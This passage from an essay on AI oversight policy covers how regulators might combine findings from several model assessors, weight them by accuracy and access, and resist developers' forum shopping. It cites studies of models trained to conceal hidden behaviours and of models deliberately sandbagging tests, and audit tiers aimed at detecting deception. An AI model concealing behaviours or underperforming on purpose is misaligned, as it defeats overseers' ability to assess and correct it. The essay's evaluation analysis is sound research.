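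These are statistical associations, and the companies that sought a third rating may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. But the incentive is clear enough that Fitch Ratings uses it in marketing, telling banks that a third rating offers "potential benefits for split ratings".

If an AI regulator adopted the same rule, developers would probably respond the same way. They would usually commission a third assessment only when the first two disagreed, and the third assessor would have a commercial reason to be lenient. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the number of assessors in advance. It could also use the worst finding, however many assessments there are, as American bank regulators proposed for credit ratings in 2008 to discourage "ratings arbitrage".

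But if the worst finding decides, one unreasonable assessor can block a company, just as it could with a veto. Bongaerts and colleagues suggest that Fitch's presence made it harder for Moody's and S&P to withhold an investment-grade rating and demand payment for it. A tie-breaking assessor can therefore protect a company from unreasonable treatment, though it can also help the company escape a justified bad finding.

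### When majorities contradict themselves

So far each assessor has given one overall verdict, but in practice a decision to release a model depends on several separate claims. Voting on each claim can produce a contradiction. List and Pettit (2002) analysed this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had first noticed it in courts with several judges.

Suppose a regulator will allow a release only if the model's safeguards hold and its weights are secure from theft. Three assessors examine both claims.

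| | The safeguards hold | The weights are secure | Both claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessor B | Yes | No | No |
| Assessor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assessor's views are consistent, yet a majority believes that the safeguards hold, a majority believes that the weights are secure, and a majority denies that both are true. The regulator should therefore allow the release if it counts votes on each claim, but refuse it if it counts votes on the overall conclusion.

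Suppose the regulator also requires a third claim, that monitoring is good, and each of the three assessors rejects a different claim. Every claim then wins by two votes to one, although all three assessors think the developer should not release the model.

A cleverer voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions at once:

- It works for every combination of views the assessors might hold, as long as each assessor is consistent.
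- It counts all the assessors equally.
- It treats every claim in the same way.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of conclusions.

A regulator therefore has to give up one of them. It could stop treating all claims alike by putting only the separate claims to a vote and deducing the conclusion from the results. Or it could give one authority the final say, as the EU does with the Commission, but then the assessors' votes would no longer decide anything.

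Another option is to accept a claim only if a large majority supports it. For the three statements in the table, more than two-thirds of the assessors would have to agree, which with three assessors means all of them. This prevents contradictions but may leave the regulator with no conclusion. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only when its members largely agree may end up in "a state of suspended animation".

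The contradiction also disappears if the assessors can be ordered, for instance from most lenient to strictest, so that on every claim those who say yes are all on one side. The majority view on each claim then matches the middle assessor's. Assessors A, B and C in the example can't be ordered this way, because B worries about theft and C about safeguards.

When a release requires every claim to be true, voting on each claim separately is never stricter than voting on the conclusion, and is sometimes more lenient. A developer that could choose the method after seeing the results would therefore prefer to count the claims separately. It could truthfully say that most assessors found the safeguards effective and most found the weights secure, without mentioning that most opposed the release. The regulator can prevent this by choosing the method in advance.

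A regulator should avoid taking a majority vote among assessors who examined different things. If one assessor tests for biological risks, another for cyber risks and a third for theft, two passes do not make up for a fail, because only one assessor checked each danger. A sensible rule would require every essential claim to be true, and would judge each claim by a majority or stricter vote among the assessors who examined it. These votes count every assessor equally, but a regulator could give more weight to the more accurate ones.

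### When nobody reports or the findings are inconclusive

A decision rule also needs a default for missing or inconclusive findings. An assessor may run out of time, lose its access or conclude that its tests cannot settle the question. If the regulator treats such findings as passes, losing an assessor helps the developer. Under the unanimity rule, losing one of the three assessors would raise the share of unacceptable models that get through from 0.8% to 4%. If the regulator treats such findings as fails, any assessor can block a release by doing nothing.

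Financial rule-makers have chosen different defaults for assets with one rating or none. The Basel rules use a single rating without adjustment. The ECB's new rule treats a private-sector asset with only one rating as if that rating were one step lower. S&P Dow Jones Indices removes bonds that have no rating.

The ECB's caution makes sense for AI too, because one pass is weaker evidence than several. If one model in ten is unacceptable, a model with a single pass and no other findings has about a 2.4% chance of being unacceptable, compared with 0.1% for a model with three passes. The real chance may be higher if the developer influenced which assessors failed to report.

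Most AI laws and bills lean towards release when evidence is missing. For example, the EU's Code of Practice excuses developers that can't find qualified evaluators, and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse without a new finding.

Some critics of AI evaluations, including campaigners for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), object that this puts the burden of proof on the public, because developers may carry on until somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous. They think serious disagreement among experts about whether AI could cause human extinction is reason enough to make developers prove their work safe first. They add that evaluators admit they cannot certify a model as safe, so a evaluation that finds no danger proves little.

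The example supports part of this objection. A model that nobody has examined has a 10% chance of being unacceptable, while one that received two passes and one fail has a 4% chance. A regulator that blocks the examined model but allows the unexamined one is inconsistent, unless it has another reason to think the unexamined model is safer.

Supporters of evaluations reply that lawmakers usually need evidence of danger before they restrict an industry, and that evaluators help provide it. A stricter law would also need skilled assessors to enforce it. American drug regulation developed in stages like this. Before 1962, a manufacturer could generally start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object to its application within a fixed period. Congress then required manufacturers to wait for the agency's approval.

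Reversing the default would be harder for AI than for drugs, because drug companies can run clinical trials but AI evaluators have no accepted way to certify a model as safe. A law requiring proof of safety today might therefore amount to a ban on new frontier models. Some of the critics would welcome a ban, but a government that did not want one would have to specify what weaker evidence it would accept.

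The default also affects how the developer behaves during the assessment. If a missing finding counts as a pass, the developer benefits from granting access late and answering questions slowly. Counting it as a fail gives the developer a strong reason to help the assessors finish, but gives the assessors less reason to hurry. A regulator could deal with both problems by blocking the release until the findings arrive, setting the assessors a deadline and replacing any that miss it.

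## How much weight each assessor should get

Majority voting gives a careless assessor's pass the same weight as a careful assessor's fail. A regulator that knows how often each assessor is wrong can make fewer mistakes by giving the more accurate ones more weight. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studied how a group should decide when its members share a goal but differ in ability. According to *Ranking of weighted majority rules*, Nitzan and Paroush proved that the best rule is always a weighted majority. A member who is right with probability *p* should get a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

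### The ideal weight

The calculation behind this formula uses odds. A 20% chance that a model is unacceptable equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For each finding, the regulator multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. To get the ratio for a fail, the regulator divides the share of unacceptable models that the assessor fails by the share of acceptable models that it fails.

Suppose assessor A is wrong 5% of the time, whether the model is acceptable or not. It fails 95% of unacceptable models and 5% of acceptable ones, so a fail from A multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Assessors B and C are each wrong 30% of the time. They pass 30% of unacceptable models and 70% of acceptable ones, so a pass from either multiplies the odds by 3/7. If A fails the model, B and C pass it, and their errors are independent, the new odds are:

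0.25 × 19 × 3/7 × 3/7 ≈ 0.87

Odds of 0.87 correspond to a probability of about 47%, so the chance that the model is unacceptable has more than doubled, even though most of the assessors passed it.

On a logarithmic scale, the assessors' weights add instead of multiplying. A's weight is log 19, or 2.94, and B's is log(7/3), or 0.85, so A can outvote three assessors like B but not four. If a regulator used the accuracy rates as weights, 95 for A and 70 each for B and C, then B and C together would outvote A. An assessor who is right only half the time gets a weight of zero.

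If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should block any model with more than a one-in-eleven chance (about 9%) of being unacceptable, including this one. If the two errors were equally harmful, the limit would be 50%, and the regulator should allow the release because this model's risk would be just under the limit. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* similarly linked the best rule to the decision-maker's preferences as well as the advisers' competence.

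Accurate weights do not always change the decision. If A were no better than B and C, the same findings would leave a 9.7% chance that the model is unacceptable, which is still just above the limit. Knowing that A is better would change the decision only if a miss were between about 1.1 and 9 times as harmful as a false alarm. The starting estimate can matter more. If only 1% of such models are unacceptable, A's fail and B and C's passes raise the chance to only 3.4%, so the regulator should allow the release.

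Most real assessors probably lean toward leniency or strictness, so their passes and fails deserve different weights. Suppose a lenient assessor passes 40% of unacceptable models but fails only 2% of acceptable ones. A fail from this assessor multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 30, while a pass divides them by only about 2.5. For a strict assessor with the opposite error rates, a fail multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and a pass divides them by 30. A regulator should therefore give the most weight to a lenient assessor's fails and a strict assessor's passes.

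Multiplying the ratios works only if the assessors' errors are independent. If B and C always make the same mistakes, C's pass adds nothing, and the chance that the model is unacceptable is 67% instead of 47%. If their errors partly overlap, the chance is between those two figures, and the effective-number formula roughly indicates how much to discount their passes.

### Averaging probabilities or multiplying them

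An assessor may report a probability instead of a pass or fail. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three ways to combine such reports:

- Linear pooling averages the probabilities.
- Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the odds. These measure the strength of evidence, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, so this method averages the assessors' evidence.
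- Multiplicative pooling adds up the assessors' evidence, as in the example of A, B and C.

The choice can determine whether a model is released. The table gives the combined probability that a model is unacceptable after two equally weighted assessors, who both started at 20%, have examined it.

| The two reports | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
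| 1% and 40% | 20.5% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

In the first row, each assessor found evidence that multiplied the odds by four. If they found different evidence, the regulator should multiply the odds by 16, which gives 80%. If they read the same document, multiplying by 16 would count it twice, so 50% is the better answer. In the second row, a regulator with a 9% limit would block the model under linear pooling and allow it under the other two methods.

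*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example of how averaging can waste information. A coin may have any bias, and all biases are equally likely. Someone who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on another flip at two-thirds. If two people each see a different flip land heads, the average of their estimates is still two-thirds, but together they have seen two heads and should put the chance at three-quarters.

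AI assessors usually share some evidence, such as public benchmark scores and the developer's own documents, and each has some of its own. The best combined judgment is then usually between the results of averaging and multiplying. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the more information forecasters share, the less a decision-maker should push the combined forecast beyond the average. A regulator could more easily judge how much the evidence overlaps by asking each assessor to list what it used.

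Linear pooling is the simplest method, but a developer could exploit it by timing its disclosures. Suppose two assessors would report 1% and 40%, and the developer has a reassuring test result that should divide the odds by three. If the assessors see the result before they report, their average is 9.3%, just above the limit. If the developer gives it to the regulator after they report, the regulator lowers the average from 20.5% to 7.9% and allows the release. Geometric pooling gives the same answer either way. Dietrich and List treat this as an argument for geometric pooling when everyone has the same information.

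A regulator may also want to trust a biologist more on biological risks and a security expert more on cyberattacks. Dietrich and List point out that linear pooling can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when the weights differ between events. Small inconsistencies may be worth accepting to make use of each expert's strengths.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

All these methods need an estimate of how good each assessor is. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-tested way to get one, known as the classical model. Analysts have used it to combine experts' judgments on nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food poisoning.

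The experts answer the questions the analysts care about, plus about 10 to 15 calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the calibration answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For example, a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Each expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

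An expert's score is the product of two measures. "Statistical accuracy" measures whether the expert's ranges contain the truth about as often as they should. An expert whose 90% ranges miss seven answers out of ten scores close to zero. "Information" is higher when the ranges are narrower, because a guess that between 0 and 11,277 samples were positive would certainly be right but would not be useful. Experts with higher scores get more weight, and those whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off get none.

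Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

To test the method fairly, researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and check the results on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, and the weighted groups outscored equally weighted ones in 26. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted groups scored higher in 42.

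The weighted groups did better mainly because their ranges were narrower. Their average statistical accuracy was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5. Narrower ranges may be worth that loss of accuracy to an engineer who needs a usable estimate. An AI regulator might prefer the wider ranges, because overconfidence about a catastrophic risk could do great harm.

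Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scoring gives experts a reason to be honest and whether the advantage holds on new questions. Clemen removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. The weighted groups won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, which biases the test against the method. When Cooke split the questions in half instead, the weighted groups won 20 of 26 comparisons.

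Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they expanded the sample to 40, though Colson and Cooke question some of those figures. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the largest favourable tests, so tests by other researchers are especially useful. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) tried the method on 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that performance weights can improve a group's judgments, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance.

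Hemming and colleagues also explain why equal weights are hard to improve on. Equal weighting is simple, needs no calibration questions, and lets the errors of a diverse group partly cancel out. One member sometimes does better than the group, but age, experience and the opinions of peers rarely predict which member will. A regulator should therefore hesitate to give an AI assessor extra weight just because it is well known.

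Weights would matter less if AI developers had more assessors. *How to weight scientists' probabilities is not a big problem* (1999) argues that if judges' assessments are positively correlated, different sets of weights give increasingly similar results as the number of judges grows. It assumes that people would rarely use fewer than ten judges, but an AI regulator may have only two or three.

Some evidence also suggests that the differences between experts are real. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel to see how much the experts would differ by luck alone, and the real experts differed far more. The answers came from the same studies, however, so the test does not show that an expert who does well this year will still do well in five years.

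### Why AI assessors have short track records

A regulator would most like to know how well an assessor recognises models that could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophes are rare, so an assessor's record contains little information about this. Suppose an assessor has approved 30 models and none has caused a disaster. If 9.5% of the models it approves cause disasters, it would still have a 5% chance of such a record (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only failure rates above about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 approvals without a disaster, and ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000.

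Even a long record without disasters may be no evidence of skill. If all 30 models were harmless, an assessor that approved everything without looking would have the same record as an excellent one. Fails are also hard to check. If the developer withholds the model, nobody may ever learn whether the fail was a false alarm. A regulator therefore needs other ways to measure accuracy.

### Planted flaws, forecasts and replication

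One option is to test assessors on models with planted flaws. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. On the easiest group of models, the agent succeeded 87% of the time with the best tool, but the tool gave little benefit on the hardest group. A regulator that tested its assessors only on easy flaws would overestimate them.

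The agent's strengths also changed with its tools. When it could read summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. If two human assessors differed this much, a single overall weight for each would be misleading, and a separate weight for each kind of danger would be better.

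AuditBench measures misses but not false alarms, because every model in it has a flaw and wrong guesses aren't penalised. A regulator needs both error rates to calculate a likelihood ratio, so it would have to mix in normal models and penalise assessors who report flaws in them.

Measuring how accurate each assessor is would also require many models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to detect models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The team classified one of five models correctly, then two of five once it was allowed to train them. Two out of five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. To show reliably that one assessor catches 90% of flaws and another only 80%, a regulator would have to test each on about 200 models. Different assessors could be tested on the same models, as long as the answers stayed secret.

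Forecasts would provide evidence faster. A regulator could ask assessors how likely outsiders are to get around a model's safeguards within a month of release, or how much its test results will improve with ten times the computing budget. These events happen often enough for the regulator to score the forecasts, although someone who predicts them well may not be as good at predicting catastrophes.

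The scoring rule has to reward honesty. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) showed that some common rules do not. Suppose an assessor believes there is a 10% chance of a serious incident, and loses weight in proportion to the gap between its forecast and what happens. Its expected error is 0.18 (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) if it reports 10%, but only 0.10 if it reports zero. The rule therefore encourages the assessor to hide the kind of small risk that a regulator wants to hear about.

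Squaring the error solves this problem. The expected penalty is then 0.09 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting zero, so the assessor does best by reporting its true estimate. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) develops other methods for learning which forecasters to trust while keeping them honest, mainly when they care only about their influence in the next round. An AI assessor may also care about future contracts or its reputation. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention that some weather forecasters report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike unexpected rain. An assessor that fears blame for a disaster might exaggerate the risk in the same way.

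A regulator can also have other assessors repeat some of an assessor's work and record how often the results hold up. The other assessors would need access to the same version of the model, even after the developer has replaced it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends stable access partly for this reason. Replication is good at exposing careless work, but if one assessor notices a danger that the others' methods can't detect, they will fail to reproduce its finding, and its judgments will get less weight even though it was right.

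### Weighting assessors by their access

Since accuracy is hard to measure, a regulator might give more weight to assessors with deeper access. The general argument for deep access is strong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows greater scrutiny by third parties. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an experiment in which several teams searched a model for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into it. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

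*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of querying one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
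| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, with partial access to model internals, logs and staff across the company | Sloppy practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
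| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including hardware tests and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-1 as achievable and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the proposal, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

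An assurance level helps a regulator decide which claims an assessor's pass supports, though it doesn't give the assessor's error rate. An AAL-1 audit can't detect hidden training runs, so a pass at that level should have no weight on whether the company has any. Limited access need not weaken a fail, however. If an assessor with only basic access gets a model to write a working cyberattack, the finding is just as strong even though the assessor couldn't read the company's emails.

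Limited access therefore weakens passes more than fails. Suppose an assessor with basic access passes 50% of unacceptable models and one with deep access passes 20%, while both fail 10% of acceptable ones. A fail multiplies the odds that a model is unacceptable by 5 with basic access and by 8 with deep access, so deep access makes it 1.6 times as strong. A pass divides those odds by 1.8 with basic access and by 4.5 with deep access, which makes it 2.5 times as strong. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce false alarms too, because assessors can repeat tests and understand the results better, which would strengthen fails further.

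Assessors need information about the model and enough time, as well as access to the model itself. Charnock and colleagues treat these three separately. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assessor that can examine a model's internals for three days may deserve less weight than one that can only query the model but has two months.

AuditBench gives another reason not to assume that deeper access means better results. Its "white-box" tools, which let the agent read or alter the target's internal workings, sometimes helped, but the three most successful tools needed no such access. One white-box method, meant to make the target more honest, reduced the success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused its tools or could not tell useful evidence from noise, so a more skilled investigator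 might have done better with the same access.

Deep access may also mean little if the developer could have altered the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions:

- Who controls the auditor?
- How many technical components do the auditor and the audited system share?
- Who could have tampered with the evidence without detection?

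An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any of the three criteria. An audit by an independent auditor with full access to ordinary company logs might therefore get only a 1, because the company could have edited the logs.

The second question matters because assessors increasingly use AI agents. An agent built on the same model family as its target may share its blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit using such an agent and the provider's own logs would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on their assumptions, including that 90% of the agent's misses have causes it shares with the target.

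Taking the lowest grade makes sense when a company might be lying, because one forged log can undermine an otherwise excellent audit. But a regulator can't put a grade of 1 into the odds calculation, because it isn't a probability. The regulator could use the grades to decide which findings to count, then weight those findings by accuracy.

The biggest problem with weighting by access is that the developer usually controls access. A developer could reduce a strict assessor's influence by giving it fewer documents and less time, while showing everything to a friendlier one. If weights depend on access, the regulator has to require the same access for every assessor.

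### Gaming, lobbying and authority

If the regulator publishes its weights, assessors will lobby for higher ones and may prepare for the flaws it uses to test them instead of learning to find real ones. Developers will also know whose opinion matters most. In the earlier example, they would gain more by persuading A than by persuading B and C together.

Keeping the weights secret would reduce these problems, but nobody outside could check whether the regulator had used them fairly. The regulator might do better to publish the scoring method and keep the test flaws secret, mixing them into the assessors' ordinary work. It could also revise the weights only on fixed dates, so it could not change them to get a particular result.

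Limiting any one assessor's weight would reduce the incentive to lobby that assessor, but it would also make the combined judgment somewhat less accurate. If A's weight were capped at twice B's, A's fail would exactly cancel the two passes, and the chance that the model is unacceptable would stay at 20% instead of rising to 47%. The regulator would still block the model if a miss were ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

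A deeper objection is that accuracy does not give anyone the right to decide. Dietrich and List distinguish "epistemic" reasons for a pooling method, which concern getting the answer right, from "procedural" ones, which concern representing everyone's opinions fairly. A small non-profit might predict dangers better than a government institute, but voters can't remove the non-profit's leaders. A government might also refuse to accept less weight than other governments that oversee the same developer.

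A regulator can answer much of this objection by weighting assessors by accuracy only on factual questions. In the example, the assessors' weighted findings give a 47% chance that the model is unacceptable. A public authority decides that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so 47% is too high. Several governments could have equal votes on how much risk is too high while giving the best assessors more weight in estimating the risk.

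The two questions are sometimes hard to separate. In METR and Anthropic's dispute over the early-warning threshold, for example, a regulator that weighted their findings would also have been weighting their views on what the threshold should mean. Defining "unacceptable" precisely before the assessment starts would reduce this problem.

Authority can also make an assessor more accurate. A government body may have classified information about threats and legal power to demand records. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AAL-4 audits will probably need government involvement for these reasons, as well as for legitimacy. A public body may therefore deserve more weight on some factual questions, such as whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model, even if private assessors are better at testing the model itself.

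Someone also has to measure the assessors' accuracy. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would be a non-profit with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Such a body could build the flawed models, run the secret tests and keep the scores. Until someone does this, a regulator could start with equal weights and change them only for a documented reason, such as an assessor missing an easy planted flaw.

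## When the developer chooses its assessor

A regulator can weigh findings sensibly only if it receives a fair sample of them. A developer that picks its own assessors can keep the sample from being fair by forum shopping, which means choosing the assessor or jurisdiction it expects to be most lenient. This biases the published findings even if every assessor is honest, and the size of the bias can be calculated with simple statistics.

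### How honest findings become biased

Suppose assessors score a model's risk from 0 to 100, and a regulator allows release if the score is below 50. The model's true score is 52. Each assessor's score is correct on average but varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer hires several assessors and publishes only the lowest score, that score will usually be too low.

With two assessors, the lower score equals the average of the two scores minus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the bias in the lower score is half the expected gap. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected gap is about 1.13 standard deviations, which makes the bias about 0.56 standard deviations.

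| Assessors hired | Bias in standard deviations | Average published score (true score 52) | Chance that it is below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 52.0 | 34% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 49.2 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 47.8 | 72% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 46.2 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 44.3 | 99% |

The bias is smaller if assessors tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two assessors have a correlation of *r*, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 cuts the bias with five assessors from 1.16 to 0.82 standard deviations. A second assessor is more useful when its errors differ from the first's, but those differences also give the developer a wider range of findings to choose from.

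A developer can exploit assessors' random errors only if it sees the findings before anyone else does. Because those errors are unpredictable, a developer that had to pick one assessor and publish the result could gain only from lasting differences in how strict assessors are. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could still exploit those differences when choosing an IVO, but they could not hide its reports from the government.

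Economists developed this idea to explain why credit ratings were too generous before the 2008 financial crisis. Borrowers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but for decades this did not seem to inflate the ratings much. Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that the growing complexity of the assets triggered the inflation. Honest agencies give a simple asset nearly identical ratings, so the seller has little to gain by hiding any of them. As assets become more complex, the agencies' ratings differ more, and the seller can profit by publishing only the best one.

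In the example, too, if the assessors' errors had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 5, the lowest of five scores would average 50.8, and the developer would get a score below 50 only 11% of the time. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that frontier models are closer to the complex assets.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models rating agencies that may inflate their ratings to win business, and investors who take those ratings at face value. Competition can make this market work worse, because a second agency gives the seller another place to shop for a good rating. Agencies are also more tempted to inflate ratings in good times, when a failure that would damage their reputation is less likely. AI assessors may face a similar temptation as long as no model they have passed has caused a disaster.

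### The case for letting assessors compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the fullest case for letting developers choose their assessor. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. They argue that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that the industry bodies that write technical standards do not answer to voters.

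Under their proposal, a government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one, but could choose which and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because any that failed to achieve the government's outcomes would risk losing its licence.

For biological weapons, an expert group would license companies that attack models to find their weaknesses. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its work "warrants high confidence" that a model does not make certain toxins easier for terrorists to produce. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and could demand more as methods of attacking models improved.

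The main attraction of letting developers choose their assessor is better methods. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety. A company that invented a cheaper or more reliable test could win customers, which would attract investors, as well as engineers who would not join a government agency. The company could also sell the same test in every country that licensed it as an assessor, so small countries would benefit from methods they could not afford to develop.

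Competition might also make oversight easier. A government would have to watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, and could compare what they reported. Each regulator would have a reason to expose a rival that was cheating to win business. A single government inspector has no rival to expose it, and if its methods are poor, developers and the public have no alternative.

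The non-profit Fathom has promoted IVOs on similar grounds. According to AI Frontiers, Fathom turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary system in which safer developers earn a seal of approval and gain a competitive advantage. It compares IVOs to Underwriters Laboratories, which tested products such as smoke alarms in the twentieth century.

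These arguments are strongest where the government can measure outcomes. If a private regulator of self-driving cars became too lenient, officials could see its customers' accident rate rise, so developers could shop only for a better price or faster service. There are no such statistics for catastrophic AI risks, so the expert group in the biological weapons example would have to judge a company's methods, and might not notice if the company lowered its standards after getting a licence.

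Rival assessors also seem unlikely to expose one another. A rival would not normally have seen the confidential evidence behind a lenient finding. It would also want to work for the same few developers, and by accusing a competitor of leniency, it would show them that it is strict.

Hadfield and Clark warn that private regulators may help their customers cheat, and that a competitive market is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for developers to switch regulators. However, easier switching helps a developer leave a regulator for being strict as well as for being expensive.

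Fathom has become more cautious too. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and acknowledges that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than compulsory.

### What happened when other industries could choose

Credit ratings provide a test of whether a new competitor raises standards. Moody's and S&P dominated the American market until Fitch grew into a serious rival. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller market share. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default.

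That result is disputed. Fitch did not enter industries at random, so some other feature of those industries might explain the higher ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tried to control for these differences and found no relationship between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence does not establish that competition made ratings worse, but neither study found that it made them stricter.

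Company audits show why shopping is hard to detect. Companies that change auditors after a bad report often get another bad report, but they might have done even worse if they had stayed. *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) used data on British companies to estimate what report each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. The estimates suggested that companies were shopping successfully, because they would have received bad reports more often with the opposite decision. This conclusion depends on the statistical model, since nobody can observe the report a company did not get.

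American banks can choose some of their supervisors by getting their charter, or operating licence, from either the federal government or a state. Supervisors differ considerably in strictness. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied state-chartered banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The banks did not choose who examined them in a given year, so the difference probably came from the supervisors.

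A bank that can predict such differences between supervisors has a reason to switch. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its bank's charter, which brought it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator that critics considered lenient. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year. One case can't show that the switch caused this. Congress later abolished the office and restricted charter changes by banks under serious enforcement orders.

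Europe's system for medical devices comes closest to a market of licensed verifiers. Manufacturers of riskier devices choose and pay a private certifier, called a notified body, approved by a national government. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, an early version of their proposal, Clark and Hadfield (2020) counted private certification of medical devices among the more hopeful examples. But the system has failed badly. A French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while holding a valid certificate. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous defects and found a certifier willing to approve it.

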